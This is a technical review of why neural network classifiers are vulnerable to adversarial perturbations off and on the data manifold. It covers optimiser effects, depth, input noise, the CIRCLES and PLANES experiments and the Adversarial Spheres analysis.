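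Suppose a linear model with weights (w₁, w₂) starts from zero and has two training inputs, (3, 1) with target 1 and (−3, −1) with target −1. Every gradient is a multiple of (3, 1), so gradient descent moves the weights along that direction and stops at (0.3, 0.1), where the model's slope perpendicular to the data is zero.

Without its memory of past gradients, Adam becomes sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. The weights move along (1, 1) and stop at (0.25, 0.25). This model also fits both points exactly, since 3 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. Its slope along the data is still 0.316, but its perpendicular slope now has size 0.158, so the normal share of its squared input gradient is 20%. All the initial weights were zero, so this normal response comes from training, and smaller initial weights can't remove it.

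The effect depends on how the data lie relative to the coordinate axes. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the second coordinate of every gradient would be zero, and sign descent would not change w₂. For data along a randomly oriented line in many dimensions, the same calculation gives a normal share of 1 − 2/π, or about 36%. For comparison, a random vector has a normal share of nearly 100%, and gradient descent from the same start gives zero.

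Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, prove a result that covers the full Adam algorithm. Suppose a least-squares problem has an exact solution whose weights are equal in size, each with the same sign as the correlation between its input coordinate and the labels. Then Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp, which all rescale coordinates, converge to that solution when started at zero. The two-point example meets this condition, so Adam also ends at (0.25, 0.25).

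Gradient descent instead finds the exact solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. As *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out, that solution also has the largest Euclidean margin. In the example, the boundary is 3.16 away from each training point under gradient descent and 2.83 away under Adam. The margin shrinks only modestly because Adam's perpendicular slope is half its slope along the data.

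This dependence on the axes also means that the proofs by Melamed and colleagues don't cover Adam. The proofs first rotate the data subspace onto coordinate axes. This rotation is harmless for gradient descent with normally distributed initial weights, because neither depends on the choice of axes, but it changes the network that Adam produces.

Evidence from nonlinear networks is less direct. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) analyses two-layer networks trained on clusters of points in the plane. Under gradient descent with very small steps, every neuron's weights end up along the first axis, while sign descent updates both coordinates. The data vary along both axes, so the result confirms that the optimiser determines which directions a network uses, but it doesn't cover directions in which the data don't vary.

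Adam also resembles sign descent for only part of training. In *Flavors of Margin* (2024), two-layer networks learned to distinguish two MNIST digits, and Adam behaved like sign descent just after the network first classified every training image correctly. The paper cites earlier proofs that Adam behaves like gradient descent in the limit of long training. One possible reason is that Adam's formula adds a small constant to each divisor. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam rescales all coordinates by nearly the same factor, so its updates follow the gradient. These updates don't undo the normal weights that built up earlier, but those weights become a smaller part of the total if the tangent weights keep growing.

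*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp on seven natural-image datasets. The networks had similar accuracy on unaltered test data, but those trained with stochastic gradient descent were much more accurate under random noise and adversarial perturbations. Ma and colleagues could remove some spatial frequencies from the training images with almost no loss of accuracy, but the optimisers produced networks with very different sensitivity to perturbations at those frequencies.

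These frequencies resemble normal directions because the images vary little along them. Each frequency pattern also extends over many pixels, so it isn't aligned with the coordinate axes, which is the case in which the two-dimensional calculation predicts a difference between optimisers. The resemblance is loose because the images do vary somewhat at these frequencies and most of the networks were convolutional. Ma and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They show that, in a linear model with three inputs, sign descent ends with larger weights than gradient descent, which makes the model less robust. None of these studies measures the normal gradient of an Adam-trained network on a known subspace.

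### Depth

He and colleagues analyse depth in linear networks, which multiply the input by L weight matrices in turn. The result is still a linear function w · x, but training changes w differently. Training still leaves the normal part of the first matrix fixed, but it changes the later matrices, which multiply the first layer's output.

He and colleagues assume very small steps and initial matrices that are balanced, meaning that successive layers have matching sizes in a precise sense. Their equations then imply a simple rule. If w_N is the normal part of w, training changes its length by the factor

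(‖w‖ after training / ‖w‖ before training)^(1 − 1/L).

The exponent reflects that L − 1 of the L layers multiply the frozen part. If the overall weights have to grow or shrink to fit the labels, the normal response grows or shrinks with them.

The table applies this rule to the first example of the previous section, where the slope along the data must reach 2. The columns give the normal slope after training from two starting points.

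| Layers | Start at (0.3, −0.7) | Start at (4, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 2 | −1.23 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −2.00 | −0.40 |

From the first starting point, five layers almost triple the normal slope, making it as large as the slope the labels require. From the second, they reduce it by over 40%. He et al. call the reduction a regularisation effect of depth and the increase a side effect, and their Theorem 2.4 gives conditions for each.

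Small initial weights put a network in the first situation, because the weights have to grow, but they still reduce the final normal slope. Dividing every layer's initial weights by three divides that slope by about three, since the later layers grow back to the size the labels require while the normal part of the first layer does not. In a deep network, though, very small weights are slow to change at first. If the overall weight vector w starts with a small length ε, the time it takes to move a distance of ε/2 is at least of order ε^(2/L − 1), where L is the number of layers. Making ε 100 times smaller multiplies this bound by 16 in a five-layer network and by 40 in a ten-layer one, and leaves it unchanged in a two-layer one.

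For ReLU networks, He and colleagues prove only upper bounds. They measure the normal response as the squared change in output when a point moves off the subspace, averaged over the subspace. The bound for a deep network contains the squared normal weights of the first layer, multiplied by the squared norm of every weight matrix from the third onwards. Adding a layer can therefore reduce or increase the bound, depending on whether the norm of its weight matrix is below or above 1. The effect of normal components can also pass through a narrow later layer, because training on data without these components doesn't teach the network to discard them.

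In experiments with ReLU networks of different depths, the mean squared change grew with the squares of the displacement and the initial normal weights. Both results arise because only the products nᵢ · z enter the network. Networks with a single hidden layer followed a visibly different curve from deeper ones, and He and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the product of matrix norms.

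### Noise in the normal directions

Adding noise to the inputs gives training examples a normal component and lets the data train the normal weights. Suppose that each input in a linear regression receives independent noise of variance s² in every normal direction, while its target y stays the same. If w_T is the tangent part of the weights, the expected loss is

½ E(w_T · x − y)² + ½ s²‖w_N‖².

The cross term drops out because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the data. The second term has the form of weight decay with coefficient s², restricted to the normal weights. Under gradient descent with small steps it gives the exponential decay that Advani and Saxe derived, with s² as the variance:

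w_N(t) = w_N(0) e^(−s²t),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The normal weights shrink substantially only after a time of order 1/s². With s = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, they fall to 1% of their initial size in about 4,600 steps. With s = 0.01 they need about 460,000 steps, far longer than the tangent weights need to fit the labels. A network trained with slight noise can therefore reach a low loss and still respond to normal displacements almost as it did at the start.

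Bishop's *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) contains the general form of this result. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) summarises it as an equivalence, under certain conditions, between input noise and a penalty often related to the squared input gradient at the training points. One condition is that the predictions are close to the labels. For a smooth function f and small s, normal noise adds two terms to the squared error. The first is s² times the squared normal gradient. The second is s² times the error multiplied by the sum of f's second derivatives in the normal directions, and it becomes negligible once the predictions are close to the labels.

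The calculation above assumes an average over unlimited noise. With one fixed noisy copy of M training examples, the normal coordinates correlate slightly with the labels by chance, and the model can use them to reduce its training error. He et al. prove that the optimal normal weights of a linear network are then at most of order 1/(s√M), so the bound is small only when M is much larger than 1/s². The chance correlation is of order 1/√M, but the normal coordinates have size s, so the weights must be 1/s times larger to use it.

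Very weak noise in a fixed dataset can therefore make the normal response worse. With s = 0.001 and 10,000 examples, 1/(s√M) is 10, far above typical initial weights. But reaching the optimum would take a time of order a million, so He and colleagues suggest stopping training early in such cases. If s√M is large, the optimum is good and stopping early would lose that benefit. Drawing fresh noise at every step avoids the problem because the chance correlations average out.

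The size of the optimal normal weights also depends on how much of the target a linear function cannot fit. For the nearly linear target x + 0.1 sin(πx), with s = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, He and colleagues calculate an optimal normal weight of 0.0066.

Their theory for deep linear networks predicts the same slow convergence, on a time scale of 1/s², and their simulations confirm it. Small random batches could speed up training, since the relevant rate within a batch can be of order s instead of s². But in a six-layer linear network with s = 0.05, the normal weights still converged slowly and the tangent weights quickly, both with batches of 50 and with the full dataset.

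ReLU networks needed much more data than linear networks to reduce the normal response by the same amount. In linear networks, the squared normal response falls in proportion to 1/(s²M). He and colleagues found that in ReLU networks it fell roughly as 1/(s²M^b), with b between 0.33 and 0.46, in experiments with one, three and five hidden layers and between one and ten normal directions. At b = 0.4, halving the squared response takes almost six times as many examples, compared with twice as many for a linear network. The exponent b rose slightly with depth, from an average of 0.37 to 0.43, and showed no clear dependence on the number of normal directions.

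All these results are for noise added only in the normal directions. If the subspace is unknown, the noise has to be added in every direction, and the tangent part of the noise moves an input to a point where its label is slightly wrong. He and colleagues estimate that this adds an error of order s² on the data themselves. Less noise improves the fit but makes the normal response larger. In the linear model, noise in every direction acts as ordinary weight decay with coefficient s², so at s = 0.1 the weight along a tangent direction of variance 1/3 shrinks by about 3%.

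### How the regularisers change a single training step

Sonthalia and colleagues compare how weight decay, input noise and a Jacobian penalty affect one gradient step in a two-layer network. Their inputs have some variance in every direction and extra variance along one direction, called the spike. They show that two components generally dominate the gradient for the first-layer weights. The residue component is a sum of the inputs, with their spike part removed, weighted by the network's current errors. The data component points along the spike.

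Weight decay suppresses both the residue and data components if it is strong enough, and neither if it is weak. Input noise in all directions preserves the residue component and suppresses the data component once the noise is large compared with the spike. In a simulation with 1,000 input dimensions, a ReLU network's residue component was barely visible without noise and reappeared with noise of variance 0.25. On MNIST, noise of variance 100 suppressed the data component and strengthened the residue component.

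Every direction in this model has some data, so none of the weights are frozen. But the residue component helps to explain how noise affects the normal weights when the clean data lie on an exact subspace. An error-weighted sum of inputs stays in the subspace without noise, but noise gives it a normal part. In the linear regression above, the average of that part is exactly the term that shrinks w_N.

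The Jacobian penalty in this study has the opposite effect from noise, suppressing the residue component and strengthening the data component. It penalises the derivatives of the output with respect to the first-layer weights, not the inputs. According to Sonthalia and colleagues' formula, the penalty's gradient is again a weighted sum of training inputs, so it can't change the normal weights when the data lie exactly on a subspace.

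In the two-layer ReLU network, a penalty on the input gradient pushes the normal gradient, the sum of uᵢnᵢ over the active neurons, towards zero at each training point. The individual normal parts nᵢ can stay large, because the terms in the sum can cancel. When a larger step off the subspace switches some neurons on or off, the cancellation can fail and the normal response can return.

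## Circles and planes in spaces of growing dimension

The ambient dimension d appears in the proofs for linear subspaces, and an experiment can vary it directly by adding input coordinates that are zero for every data point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built two datasets, CIRCLES and PLANES, to do this. The shape of the data and the difficulty of separating the classes stay fixed while the codimension grows.

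### The datasets and the decision axis

CIRCLES consists of two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, in the plane of the first two coordinates. Each circle is a class. The training and test sets each have 1,000 random points per circle. This sampling is dense, unlike the sampling in an earlier experiment with high-dimensional spheres.

PLANES consists of two parallel squares with side length 20, one at x_d = 0 and the other at x_d = 2, again with one class each. The coordinates between the second and the last are all zero. The training points form a 15 × 15 grid with spacing √2 on each square, 450 points in total, so every point of a square is within distance 1 of a training point. The test points lie at the centres of the grid cells, as far from the training points as possible.

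The decision axis is the set of inputs whose nearest data-manifold points belong to two or more classes. It is the boundary that stays as far as possible from every class, and in both datasets its smallest distance from the data is 1. A classifier with this boundary therefore correctly classifies the whole tube of radius ε around the data for any ε below 1.

In PLANES, the decision axis is the set where x_d = 1. In CIRCLES, an input at distance ρ from the centre, measured within the plane, and at distance h from the plane has squared distances (ρ − 1)² + h² and (ρ − 3)² + h² to the two circles. These are equal when ρ = 2, whatever the value of h, so the decision axis is a circle of radius 2 extended through all the added coordinates. Changing only the added coordinates never moves an input across this axis, so a network whose answer changes as a result is responding to coordinates that don't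 affect which circle is closer.

### Robustness falls as coordinates are added

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units on CIRCLES and attacked them in two ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of length ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes 30 shorter steps and recomputes the direction each time. Averaged over 20 retrainings, robustness to both attacks fell steadily as the codimension rose. This happened with both Adam and stochastic gradient descent, but results varied much less between retrainings with stochastic gradient descent.

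A shortage of hidden units is an unlikely cause. Within the plane, a ReLU network's decision boundary is made of straight segments, and it needs at least π/arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε)) of them to stay more than ε away from both circles. The minimum is three segments at ε = 0, eight at ε = 0.9 and 23 at ε = 0.99, and 100 hidden units are enough for this. The same polygon works in any ambient dimension when extended through the added coordinates.

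The added coordinates are a more likely source. In these coordinates the circles behave exactly like data on a plane, so training leaves their first-layer weights at their initial values. This also holds for Adam, because the plane is aligned with the coordinate axes. Training does change the weights along the radius, the only normal direction that carries information about the label.

Suppose a linear model on PLANES computes x_d − 1 plus s times one of the added coordinates. It classifies both squares perfectly for every value of s, but its decision boundary is only 1/√(1 + s²) away from them. The distance is 1 at s = 0, 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.32 at s = 3. When s is nonzero, the shortest attack combines the two kinds of normal direction, moving partly towards the other class and partly along the added coordinate, which is useless for classification.

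However, frozen weights would not obviously produce a steady decline. If the initial weights have variance 1/d, the gradient estimate from the linear case makes the slope in the added coordinates proportional to √((d − 2)/d), provided the network learns the same thing within the plane at every d. This factor is zero at codimension 1, 0.90 at codimension 10 and 0.99 at codimension 100, so most of the decline should occur at low codimension. What the network learns within the plane may also change, since its initial weights there shrink as d grows. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell didn't measure the slope in the added coordinates separately, so their results don't show how it changes with d.

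It also can't separate the effects of codimension and ambient dimension, because the intrinsic dimension k is fixed and the other two rise together. But ambient dimension can't be the whole explanation, because networks in simulations by Haldar and colleagues became more robust when only the intrinsic dimension rose.

### Why a nearest-neighbour classifier stays robust

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell applied one to the adversarial examples they had made for the CIRCLES networks, and its accuracy was essentially perfect at every perturbation size and codimension. This is a weak test by itself, because the attacks targeted the networks, not the nearest-neighbour classifier.

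Moving an input a distance h into the added coordinates adds h² to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest training point stays the closest. The added coordinates therefore have no effect on the classifier's output, however many there are.

Movement within the plane can still cause errors if the training points are too sparse. A theorem in the same paper guarantees correct answers throughout the tube of radius ε if every point of the manifold is within 2(1 − ε) of a training point, where 1 is the distance from the data to the decision axis. With 1,000 random points on the outer circle, the largest gap between neighbours is typically about 0.14, so no point is much more than 0.07 from a training point, and the guarantee holds against any attack up to ε ≈ 0.96.

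The classifier was also perfect on PLANES, but the layout may have helped. If both squares use the same grid, as the description suggests, each training point has a counterpart directly opposite, and the nearest-neighbour boundary coincides with the decision axis. Without this alignment, the guarantee for flat data holds only up to ε = 0.75 for 450 points with the same maximum distance of 1.

### Adversarial training and the covering argument

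At every step, adversarial training replaces each training point with the most damaging perturbed version an attack can find within a chosen radius. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on PLANES this way, using projected gradient descent with radius 1. The perturbed points leave the subspace, so the weights in the added coordinates now receive gradients. The networks still made errors on perturbations shorter than 1, and the perturbations needed to cause them got shorter as the codimension rose. Enlarging the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then to 6,498 improved robustness, mainly at low codimension. Even with 6,498 points, the networks were less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

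Their explanation is about coverage. At best, adversarial training guarantees correct answers inside balls of radius 1 around the training points. The number of balls needed to cover the squares themselves doesn't depend on d. To cover the tube of radius 1 around a k-dimensional flat region, the combined volume of the balls must be at least that of the tube, which requires a number of balls that grows at least as fast as

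((d − k)/2π)^(k/2)

times the k-dimensional volume of the region. For one of the squares, the exact form of the bound is 400d/(2π), or about 64d. That is roughly 760 balls at codimension 10 and 32,000 at codimension 500. At codimension 500, the 225 balls on one square of the original grid fill at most 0.7% of the tube, and the 3,249 balls of the densest grid fill at most 10%.

But this bound applies to a tube with the same radius as the balls. An input at height 1 above a square is within distance 1 of only one point of that square, the one directly below it, so no finite training set on the square can cover the whole tube. A finite set can cover a thinner tube, of radius ε < 1. If every point of the square is within δ of a training point, an input at height ε is at most √(ε² + δ²) from a training point, so the balls cover the tube whenever δ ≤ √(1 − ε²), a condition that doesn't involve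 d.

| Training points | Largest distance δ to a training point | Radius of tube covered, at any codimension |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,682 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 6,498 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The densest grid covers every perturbation up to length 0.97 but fills at most a tenth of the full tube's volume. This is possible because in 500 normal dimensions nearly all of a tube's volume lies near its surface, and the inner tube of radius 0.97 holds less than a millionth of the full tube's volume.

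Poor coverage can explain the errors at 450 points but can't explain much at 6,498, where a network that was correct in every ball would be correct almost all the way to the decision axis. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), reports that even much denser sampling did not notably improve robustness at high codimension. The networks must therefore have made errors inside the balls they were trained on.

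The same follow-up contains a more direct test of the covering argument. It replaces the balls with Voronoi cells, where the cell of a training point consists of all inputs closer to it than to any other training point. The cells fill the entire space and leave no gaps. The measure of robustness is the accuracy under attack averaged over all perturbation sizes up to the largest one tested:

| Training region | Codimension 10 | Codimension 500 |
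|---|---|---|
| Balls of radius 1 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Voronoi cells | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The cells do better at both codimensions, as the covering argument predicts. But robustness drops by 0.07 in both rows, so removing the gaps did not reduce the effect of codimension.

One possible cause is that the attack used in training fails to find the errors that training is supposed to correct. In a two-dimensional version of PLANES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that the adversarially trained network's loss gradient was almost zero near the data and large only near the decision axis. Projected gradient descent takes small steps where the gradient is small, and it stopped short of the decision axis after drifting partly along the data. FGSM and BIM take steps that don't depend on the size of the gradient, and both got close to the axis. However, this network had learned roughly the right boundary,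 and the codimension was only 1. It is unknown whether the same failure causes the errors at codimension 500.

Haldar and colleagues argue that the perturbed points used in adversarial training fill a region of full dimension, which closes the gap between intrinsic and ambient dimension and should remove off-manifold attacks. They add that a higher-dimensional region needs many more samples. On PLANES, training with perturbed points solved only part of the problem, and adding training points helped little at high codimension.

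### How closely the perturbations follow the normal space

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between adversarial perturbations and the normal space of CIRCLES. They used FGSM with a step of length 1 on networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, again with 20 retrainings. Most perturbations were within 10 degrees of the normal space at every codimension. They present this as evidence that adversarial perturbations point off the manifold.

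They give no baseline for random directions, but one is easy to calculate. A circle has one tangent direction, so a unit vector lies within 10 degrees of the normal space when its tangent component t is smaller than sin 10°, or 0.174. For a random direction in d dimensions, the probability density of t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). Integrating it gives the last column:

| Codimension | Added coordinates | FGSM perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
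|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 9 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 99 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 499 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the networks' perturbations are far closer to the normal space than random directions are. At codimension 100 there is little difference. At codimension 500 the perturbations are farther from the normal space, with 7% of them more than 10 degrees away, compared with roughly one in 10,000 random directions. This agrees with Bordt and colleagues, who found that trained networks' gradients have a larger tangent part than random vectors. The high percentages in the last two rows are due to the dimension of the space and provide almost no information about the networks.

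The low-codimension results are informative, but they don't measure fragility in useless directions. At codimension 1 there are no added coordinates, so the only normal direction is the radius, and any network that separates the circles has to change its output along it. An ideal classifier whose output depends only on the radius would score 100% at every codimension and be as robust as possible.

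At codimension 10, the angle doesn't show whether a perturbation points along the radius or into the nine added coordinates. Telling these apart requires splitting each perturbation into its tangent, radial and added-coordinate parts, which is easy on CIRCLES because all three are known exactly.

### Perturbations that are neither tangent nor normal

The attacks on CIRCLES and PLANES could move in any direction. Zhang and colleagues, whose example of a line segment and a slotted decision boundary appeared earlier, also work out how much a study can miss if it searches the tangent and normal directions separately. For a perturbation budget ε, they define four risks, each a probability over random data points:

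- The standard risk is the probability that the classifier is wrong at the data point itself.
- The in-manifold risk is the probability that it gives a wrong answer somewhere on the manifold within distance ε of the point.
- The normal risk is the probability that some perturbation of length at most ε in the point's normal space produces a wrong answer.
- The adversarial risk is the probability that a perturbation of length less than ε in any direction does so.

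Their Theorem 1 bounds the adversarial risk by the sum of the standard risk, the normal risk, the in-manifold risk at budget 2ε, and a fourth term they call the nearby-normal risk. The theorem requires ε to be small enough that every input in the tube has a unique nearest point on the manifold.

The proof starts with an adversarial example x′ within ε of a data point x. Let x″ be the point of the manifold nearest to x′. Since x′ is within ε of both points, x″ is within 2ε of x. If the classifier is wrong at x″, x counts toward the in-manifold risk. If it is right there, x′ is an adversarial example in the normal direction of x″. Then x may be safe in its own normal directions but still vulnerable because of a neighbour, and such points count toward the nearby-normal risk.

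The slotted boundary shows that this extra term can't be dropped. With n slots of width 1/n² on a segment of length 1, the normal risk is 1/n. Once n exceeds 1/(√3 ε), every point on the segment is within √3 ε/2 of a slot, measured along the segment. At the slot, the boundary is ε/2 from the segment, so the point's straight-line distance to the boundary is at most √(3ε²/4 + ε²/4) = ε. For ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the in-manifold risk is zero and the normal risk is 1%, but the adversarial risk is 100%.

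The normal risk in this case tends to zero as n grows but never reaches it, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it describes the normal and in-manifold risks as both zero. The difference matters because, by the second part of Theorem 1, the nearby-normal risk vanishes if the normal risk is exactly zero. On CIRCLES, a network that classifies both circles perfectly and has no normal risk at some ε below 1 therefore has no adversarial risk at that ε either. The in-manifold term vanishes because the other circle is 2 away, farther than a 2ε step can reach.

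Zhang and colleagues checked the bound on small datasets where both classes share one manifold. One was a unit circle in the plane, labelled by the sign of the first coordinate, with attacks that could change each coordinate by at most ε. At ε = 0.2, an ordinary network had an adversarial risk of 12.8%. The first coordinate is within 0.2 of zero on the same fraction of the circle, and an attack can succeed there by moving a point along the circle into the other class. The experiment is consistent with the bound, but the measured risk reflects the layout of the labels rather than any weakness off the manifold.

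They also suggest that training could concentrate on the normal risk alone. Their results on the other manifold, a flat square in three dimensions, indicate when this would help. With a single wavy boundary between the classes and ε = 0.5, the adversarial risk was 24.7% after ordinary training, 25.0% after training on random displacements in the normal direction, and 18.6% after adversarial training in all directions. The network trained on normal displacements had a normal risk of 0.4%, so almost all of its adversarial risk came from movement towards the label boundary within the square. That source of risk is absent on data like CIRCLES, where each class has its own manifold.

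## Concentric spheres, where the normal direction carries the label

CIRCLES has a single tangent direction and up to 500 normal ones. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses nearly the opposite arrangement. Its dataset is two spheres centred on the origin in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each sphere is one class, and the points are spread uniformly over it.

Each sphere has intrinsic dimension 499 in a 500-dimensional input space, so its codimension is 1. The only normal direction is radial, and it leads to the other class, so no normal direction is unrelated to the label. The spheres also span the whole input space, so weight components that stay at their initial values during training can't explain how the network behaves off the spheres.

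The ideal decision boundary is the sphere of radius 1.15, which is 0.15 from each class. As with two circles in a plane, separating the classes requires some sensitivity along the radius. A random direction has a normal share of 1/500, so a normal share near 1 would show that the network had learned the task, whereas on CIRCLES at high codimension it would be expected by chance.

### A search confined to the sphere

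Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, using each point only once. The trained network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, so its error rate on each sphere is below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

They looked for errors with a version of projected gradient descent that stays on the data manifold. Each step moves the input towards the wrong label and then rescales it to its original length. This keeps the correct label the same, because the label depends only on length. The new point is as probable as the old one because the data are uniform on each sphere.

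Starting from random points, this search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart. So errors too rare to show up in 20 million random tests lie close to typical data points. These adversarial errors are also on the data manifold, which makes the dataset a counterexample to the claim that such errors must lie off it.

The search found extreme cases when it continued past the first error until it converged. Gilmer and colleagues plotted the plane through two of the resulting directions, and the network assigned every outer-sphere point in that plane to the inner sphere. In a plane through two random directions, the network's decision boundary was close to the ideal circle.

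The network is vulnerable both on and off the manifold, but the nearest errors off it are about half as far away. Starting from the inner sphere, the nearest point between the spheres that the network assigned to the outer class was 0.08 away on average, at an average distance of 1.07 from the centre. By Pythagoras, such a step is about 0.07 outwards and 0.04 sideways, so the change in radius accounts for roughly three quarters of its squared length. With the ideal boundary, the shortest step to the outer class would be 0.15.

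The effect depends on dimension. With two circles in the plane, the same network trained on 100 points made no visible errors on either circle. The search starts to find errors somewhere between 60 and 100 dimensions. One version of the paper gives about 60 as the highest dimension without errors, and the September 2018 version reports none below 100.

The ReLU network used batch normalisation, which rescales each hidden unit according to its values across the current training batch. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) tested batch normalisation on the two-dimensional version of the dataset. The network with it classified 94.83% of points correctly, compared with 96.06% for the network without it, and could not be trained at a learning rate that worked for the other network. Batch normalisation may therefore have made the ReLU results somewhat worse, but a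 difference of about one percentage point in two dimensions is weak evidence about its effect in 500.

### The quadratic network

The decision boundary of a ReLU network is hard to describe exactly. Gilmer and colleagues therefore also studied a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units that squares each unit's input, adds up the squares, multiplies the sum by a learned number and adds a constant. After a rotation of the input axes and a rescaling of the output, this network computes

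f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² − 1,

where z is the rotated input and the 500 coefficients αᵢ come from the trained weights. A negative output means the inner sphere and a positive one the outer sphere.

On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the coefficients. This average stays below 1 at every point only if every αᵢ is below 1, because the point at distance 1 along axis i gives all the weight to αᵢ. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69, so the sum exceeds 1 at every point only if every αᵢ is above 1/1.69, or 0.592. The network makes no errors exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.592 and 1.

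At a random point the weights zᵢ² are spread over all 500 coordinates, so the weighted average is close to the plain mean of the coefficients. A network can therefore classify almost every point correctly even when many coefficients are wrong, as long as their mean is right. The errors lie near the axes whose coefficients are wrong, and random points almost never fall there.

The same averages give the gradient, whose i-th component is 2αᵢzᵢ. At a typical point of the inner sphere:

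- The radial part is 2 Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ², or about twice the mean of the coefficients.
- The squared length of the whole gradient is 4 Σᵢ αᵢ²zᵢ², or about four times the mean of αᵢ².
- Subtracting the squared radial part leaves four times the variance, so the tangential part is about twice the standard deviation of the coefficients.

The mean therefore determines the sensitivity in the normal direction, which the task requires. The spread determines the sensitivity along the sphere, which is useless for the task because moving along the sphere never changes the label.

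To estimate the error rate, Gilmer and colleagues write z as u/‖u‖, where the coordinates of u are independent standard normal variables. A point of the inner sphere is then misclassified when Σᵢ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. This sum has mean μ = Σᵢ (αᵢ − 1) and variance σ² = 2 Σᵢ (αᵢ − 1)². Approximating the sum as normal gives an error rate of Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula is from the paper's appendix, and the main text prints it with the wrong σ and a wrong sign. They warn that the approximation may be inaccurate for very rare errors.

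The table applies these formulas to coefficients with a mean of 0.796, halfway between the two limits. The standard deviations in the third and fourth rows give error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.

| Coefficients | Standard deviation | Radial gradient | Tangential gradient | Normal share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.796 | 0 | 1.59 | 0 | 1.00 | zero |
| Half just above 0.592, half just below 1 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 0.94 | zero |
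| Moderate spread | 0.28 | 1.59 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Wide spread | 0.44 | 1.59 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Half 0, half 1.59 | 0.80 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.50 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The tangential gradient distinguishes a perfect network from one that ignores half of its input, but the radial gradient does not, because it is the same in every row. In the fourth row, a typical inner point has an output of −0.204 and a slope of 0.87 along the sphere, so the nearest on-manifold error is about 0.23 away. This is about twice the distance to the boundary straight outwards, which is 0.12. The ratio was similar in the searches on the ReLU network.

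### How much data a perfect solution needs

The quadratic network reached a perfect solution, with every coefficient within the limits, when it was trained on 50 million fresh points. When it was trained repeatedly on a fixed set of one million points, it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were outside the limits, so adversarial examples existed on the spheres.

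The paper is inconsistent about how many coefficients were wrong. In the September 2018 version, the text gives 325 out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. Another version has 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in the text, but its caption gives the training set size as 100,000. The formula doesn't show which count is correct, since either is possible with either error rate.

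The size of the training set matters more than the count. A general quadratic function of this type in 500 dimensions has 125,250 free coefficients before the rotation. A million training examples is about eight times that number, but 100,000 is fewer, and a network with more free coefficients than examples is unlikely to get all the coefficients right.

Gilmer and colleagues also started the quadratic network from a perfect solution and continued training. Adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps, and the worst-case loss rose sharply while the average test loss kept falling. Training lowers the loss by making the network more confident on typical points, where its output depends on the mean of the coefficients. The loss doesn't keep each coefficient within its limits unless a training point happens to fall where the network is wrong.

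A network can also be too small to classify every point correctly and still have a very low estimated error rate. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units has at least 1,000 coefficients equal to zero, so its output doesn't depend on at least half of the input directions. After training, its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. When half the coefficients are zero, their standard deviation is at least as large as their mean, so at a typical point the tangential component of the gradient must be at least as large as the radial component.

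*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows how to construct errors for a classifier of this kind, which measures only the length of some of the coordinates. The attack starts from a point on the outer sphere and shrinks those coordinates until their length falls below the classifier's threshold. It then enlarges the ignored coordinates to bring the point back to the outer sphere. If the classifier uses half of the coordinates and its threshold lies midway between the typical values for the two classes, the attack moves the point about 0.14 in any high dimension, but the error rate on random points shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

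### The bound that links error rate and distance

Gilmer and colleagues prove that on a sphere, errors can't be both common and far away. Suppose a classifier of any kind has accuracy p on the inner sphere, with p at least one half and below 1. Their Theorem 5.1 states that the average distance from a random point of the sphere to the nearest error on the sphere is of order at most

Φ⁻¹(p)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and d is the ambient dimension.

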